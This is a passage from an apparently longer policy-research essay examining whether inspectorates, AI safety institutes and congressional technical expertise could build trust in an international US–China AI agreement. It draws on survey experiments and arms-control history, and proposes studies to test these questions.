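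Strong supporters of climate cooperation preferred every outside monitor to their own government. Among people with little enthusiasm for cooperation, monitoring by the United Nations or Greenpeace reduced support, perhaps because they expected those monitors to push for deeper emissions cuts. An AI inspectorate staffed by people who had campaigned for a ban might have the same problem.

The sizes of these effects would not carry over to AI. In *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, a conjoint experiment from April 2021, raising the cost of a vaccination agreement from $1 to $20 per household cut support by 18 points. In the climate study, an extra cost of roughly $50 a month cut support by about 10 points. Americans may have cared less about vaccinating the world, but people in such experiments also judge each cost against the others they are shown.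 Conjoint experiments are better at showing the direction of a term's effect on opinion than its size.

*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* found in experiments that people are readier to accept costly climate policies when other countries act too. Yet *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019), a survey experiment with about 3,000 people in each of China and the United States, concluded that support would probably survive if other countries broke their promises. These findings can both hold if people prefer to act alongside other countries but don't withdraw their support when those countries fall short. If support can survive evidence that a treaty is failing, a rise in support is weak evidence that people have come to expect the treaty to succeed.

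On AI, a conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg comes closest to testing this. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries compared proposals that put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Safety beat innovation by 12 points, about four times the margin by which international rules beat national ones. The international margin was wider for military AI. Support for international rules came from five of the countries, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The proposals didn't mention inspectors or penalties, so the experiment can't show whether either would make an international agreement more popular, let alone persuade people that it could work.

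Americans seem to want arms control talks even with a government they distrust. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*, surveyed 1,000 American adults in autumn 2023 and found that 88% favoured negotiating a nuclear treaty with China. The most common reason opponents gave was that China would cheat (39%). The researchers advise advocates to explain verification. This advice is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they didn't vary the treaty's terms.

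### Whether a concession reassures

A few experiments on concessions have measured what people believe about a rival. They are relevant here because accepting inspectors is a concession. Scholars of international relations call a concession a costly signal if a government that planned to cheat would be unlikely to make it. In theory, a costly signal should reassure everyone who sees it.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested this on the American public with two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's nuclear programme and allowed international inspections. People who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so the signals widened the divide in opinion. Suppose that trusting people raise their estimate that a rival will comply from 50% to 70%, while distrustful people stay at 10%. If the groups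 are equally large, the average rises from 30% to 40%, but the gap between them grows from 40 points to 60. The higher average would overstate the gain for a government that needs votes from both groups.

*Quick on the Draw* found a second obstacle. Americans saw mobilising a small part of an army as a credible sign of hostility, but didn't see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. If people judge AI agreements the same way, one report of an undeclared data centre might reduce confidence more than several years of clean inspections would raise it.

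Both findings are relevant to the three-quarters of American voters who had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement. If China opened its data centres to inspectors, specialists would have good reason to revise their views, but many of these voters might not change theirs.

### Safety institutes and inspectors

Governments have already set up bodies that might earn trust. Scholefield and colleagues report that by early 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had AI safety institutes or similar bodies. That January the British institute published the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the evidence on AI risks and had contributors from 33 countries.

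These bodies mainly produce evidence about danger. A reader who trusted the whole report might worry more about losing control of AI, and might therefore expect governments to become more willing to sign an agreement. But they would learn little about whether China was keeping a promise, because the institutes test models and summarise research and don't search for hidden chips.

Officials cite the institutes for different purposes. Burnham used a letter from the British institute to argue for international principles, while Baroness Lloyd used its testing record to defend a policy that did not include a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko talked to people who worked there before telling the House of Lords that a moratorium would be unenforceable. If their advice shaped his view, a trusted body made at least one legislator less confident in an agreement, and he may have been right. Trust in an institute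 should bring people's beliefs closer to its findings, whether or not they support an agreement.

The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues review, suggests imagining a result that would persuade policymakers and the public that a model was too dangerous to develop further, then working backwards to a test that could produce it. His example is a randomised trial of whether AI enables people without expertise to make a biological weapon. An official can easily dismiss a model's high score on biology questions, because a model that answers them well might not help such people. The same reasoning could apply to verification. A legislator would find it easier to interpret a trial in which a hostile team tries to hide 10,000 chips than an engineer's assurance that sensors work.

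An inspectorate would go further and report on whether states were complying. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its record shows that an inspectorate can lose credibility and that governments can ignore a credible one. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its declared sites. The agency then obtained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. In March 2003 its director told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later and found no revived programme. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Trump's main objection was to the terms, which he thought too weak,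 so more reliable inspections would not have addressed it.

The public may never hear of an inspectorate's work. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, included inspections of each other's bases. Smetana and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2023, more than 12 years after the treaty came into force, and found that only 15% said they knew what it dealt with, while about half had never heard of it. The inspections can't have done much to build confidence among people who didn't know about them. An inspectorate is more likely to change the minds of legislators and officials, who have reason to read its reports.

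How an inspectorate makes decisions could also affect its credibility. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) warns that bodies that depend heavily on consensus can become gridlocked, and cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls. If an AI inspectorate needed every member's consent to publish a finding, an accused government could block any finding against it. Legislators would then have little reason to be reassured by a lack of adverse reports.

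According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major arms control agreements outside the nuclear field have required verification since the Second World War, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe. Environmental treaties offer more cases of scientific advice. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* reports that policymakers and analysts regard the ozone agreement's three scientific panels as key pillars of it. The climate negotiations also have sophisticated scientific committees, but their influence has differed considerably from that of the ozone panels. The study concludes that the design of such bodies matters but is seldom decisive.

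No published survey appears to have asked whether officials or citizens trust the findings of AI safety institutes, or whether that trust makes them readier to rely on an agreement. RAND found that Americans who valued monitoring leaned towards a multinational partnership, but this concerns whom they would want in charge. A simple experiment could begin to answer the question by telling all respondents that a search of China had found no undeclared data centres, and randomly attributing the search to American intelligence, the Chinese government, or inspectors from both countries and several neutral ones. Respondents would then estimate the chance that a hidden data centre existed. Because the finding would be the same for everyone, differences between the groups would measure the credibility of each source.

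### Expertise inside a legislature

Congress once had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports between 1972 and 1995, including a 1988 study of which nuclear tests might escape detection. Committee chairs requested the studies, and a board of 12 legislators, split evenly between the parties, approved them. Congress closed the office as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

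Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes what has replaced it. A science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full substitute. Privately funded fellowships place technologists in members' offices, though critics say some have links to the technology industry. Companies also brief staff directly. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, points out that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also revenue at stake in the rules on chip sales.

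Independent advice might have helped Congress in the dispute over chip tracking. When the industry association called tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, an engineer working for Congress could have asked for a demonstration. Money is not the main obstacle to hiring one. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars, and one estimate puts the cost of an equivalent closer to $100 million. By comparison, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025. Kosar says Congress could fund such an office at whatever level it liked but doesn't seem to want to.

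Training for staff is cheaper and easier to arrange. In the summer of 2025, 24 congressional aides attended a three-day course at Stanford University. Stanford HAI's *AI Reshapes Global Power* (2025) reports that the political scientist Colin Kahl told them the United States and China should find common ground on dangerous AI, as rivals did on arms control in the Cold War. Other speakers stressed competition with China. Stanford published no measure of whether the course left aides more or less hopeful about an agreement. The campaigners' briefings in Britain also lack such a measure, though a university course may attract aides with no prior sympathy for a ban.

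Members of Congress rarely need to become experts if they can rely on a colleague who is one. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) modeled this mathematically for arms treaties in *The Ratification Premium*. In the model, the president and a specialist in Congress know whether the rival would comply, but the legislator with the deciding vote does not. A dovish president would like to cut weapons even if the rival cheated, so the president's signature reveals little about whether the rival would comply. An endorsement from a hawkish specialist reveals much more, because a hawk would normally reject an unsafe deal.

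Suppose a senator thinks a rival is equally likely to keep a treaty or break it. A hawkish specialist would endorse the treaty 90% of the time if the rival were going to comply and 20% of the time if not, so the specialist's endorsement should raise the senator's estimate of compliance from 50% to 82%. A dovish specialist might endorse it 95% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, so that endorsement alone should raise the estimate only to 54%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a hawk's endorsement can be more informative than a dove's. Hammond's remark that Congress lacks technical talent "especially on the right" matters because the people whose approval would be most informative have the least help in judging a treaty.

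Presidents sometimes have to make concessions to get a treaty ratified. Kreps and colleagues compare four treaties and find that Richard Nixon and George W. Bush won ratification without trouble, while Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama had to offer more military spending elsewhere. Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Carter came close to a similar bargain before a series of crises changed American views of the Soviet Union. In the model, a sufficiently hawkish specialist's endorsement stays credible even when the specialist's colleagues know about the bargain. The four cases fit the model, but they record only votes and bargains, so they can't show whether senators followed a hawkish colleague because the endorsement persuaded them or because it gave them political cover.

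Expertise might also be less persuasive in a committee than in private. On his website, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups initially estimated an adversary's resolve to be higher than individuals did, and revised their estimates less after receiving new information. An aide who had learned how inspections work might persuade one member in private but not a whole committee.

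### Which comes first

All these institutions may be a result of belief in an agreement rather than a cause of it, if governments admit inspectors once they already want a deal and expect it to hold. *Governing dual-use technologies* gives this some support, since it predicts that countries will tolerate more intrusive checks when they see more danger. The American seismometers in Kazakhstan, for example, needed Gorbachev's permission. Institutions can also lose their purpose when leaders change. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

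Public opinion matters to arms control, but less than campaigners might hope. CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* cites research showing that public pressure influenced every stage of Cold War arms control, from the agenda to implementation. Yet New START expired in February 2026 even though 91% of Americans supported caps on the two arsenals, according to NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* NTI, which campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, commissioned the poll. The 91% figure measures support, and many of those supporters may have doubted that Russia would respect a new cap.

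A small institution can come before any consensus. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, largely to promote civilian nuclear power, and it began modest inspections in the early 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave the agency a far larger job, and negotiators could assign that job to existing inspectors. But the Cuban Missile Crisis also happened between 1957 and 1968, so the sequence can't show how much the agency contributed to governments' willingness to sign.

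*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a version of this reply that doesn't depend on persuading anyone at first. It argues that tracking all AI chips now would make a secret data centre much less likely, whatever people thought about a treaty, and that well-informed people should then revise their beliefs. A sceptic can still ask why governments would agree to track chips. One answer is that export controls already give the United States its own reasons to know where its chips are.

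A lottery could distinguish between the two explanations in Congress. Suppose 200 congressional offices applied for 100 technical fellows, and the organisers drew the winners at random. Researchers would confidentially ask each office's lead aide on AI the four feasibility questions before the draw and again a year later. If fellows change beliefs, the winners' answers would shift relative to the losers'. If expertise merely follows belief, the two groups would still answer alike, though both might differ from offices that didn't apply. If estimates vary as much as in the earlier calculations, 100 offices in each group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about ten points.

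Researchers can't assign an inspectorate at random, so they would have to rely on timing and a second agreement for comparison. They could question the same officials before the United States and China announced a joint inspectorate, again before it began work, and again after it published its first findings. Each time, they would ask whether China would keep to the AI limit and whether it would keep a trade deal that had no inspectors. Warmer relations should raise confidence in both agreements. If confidence in the AI limit rose by 15 points and confidence in the trade deal by 10, the inspectorate could account for at most about five points. If those five points appeared before the inspectors started work, officials would have been responding to the decision to admit them. A rise that came only after the inspectors published findings that embarrassed one of the two governments would be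 much better evidence that the institution itself had changed minds.
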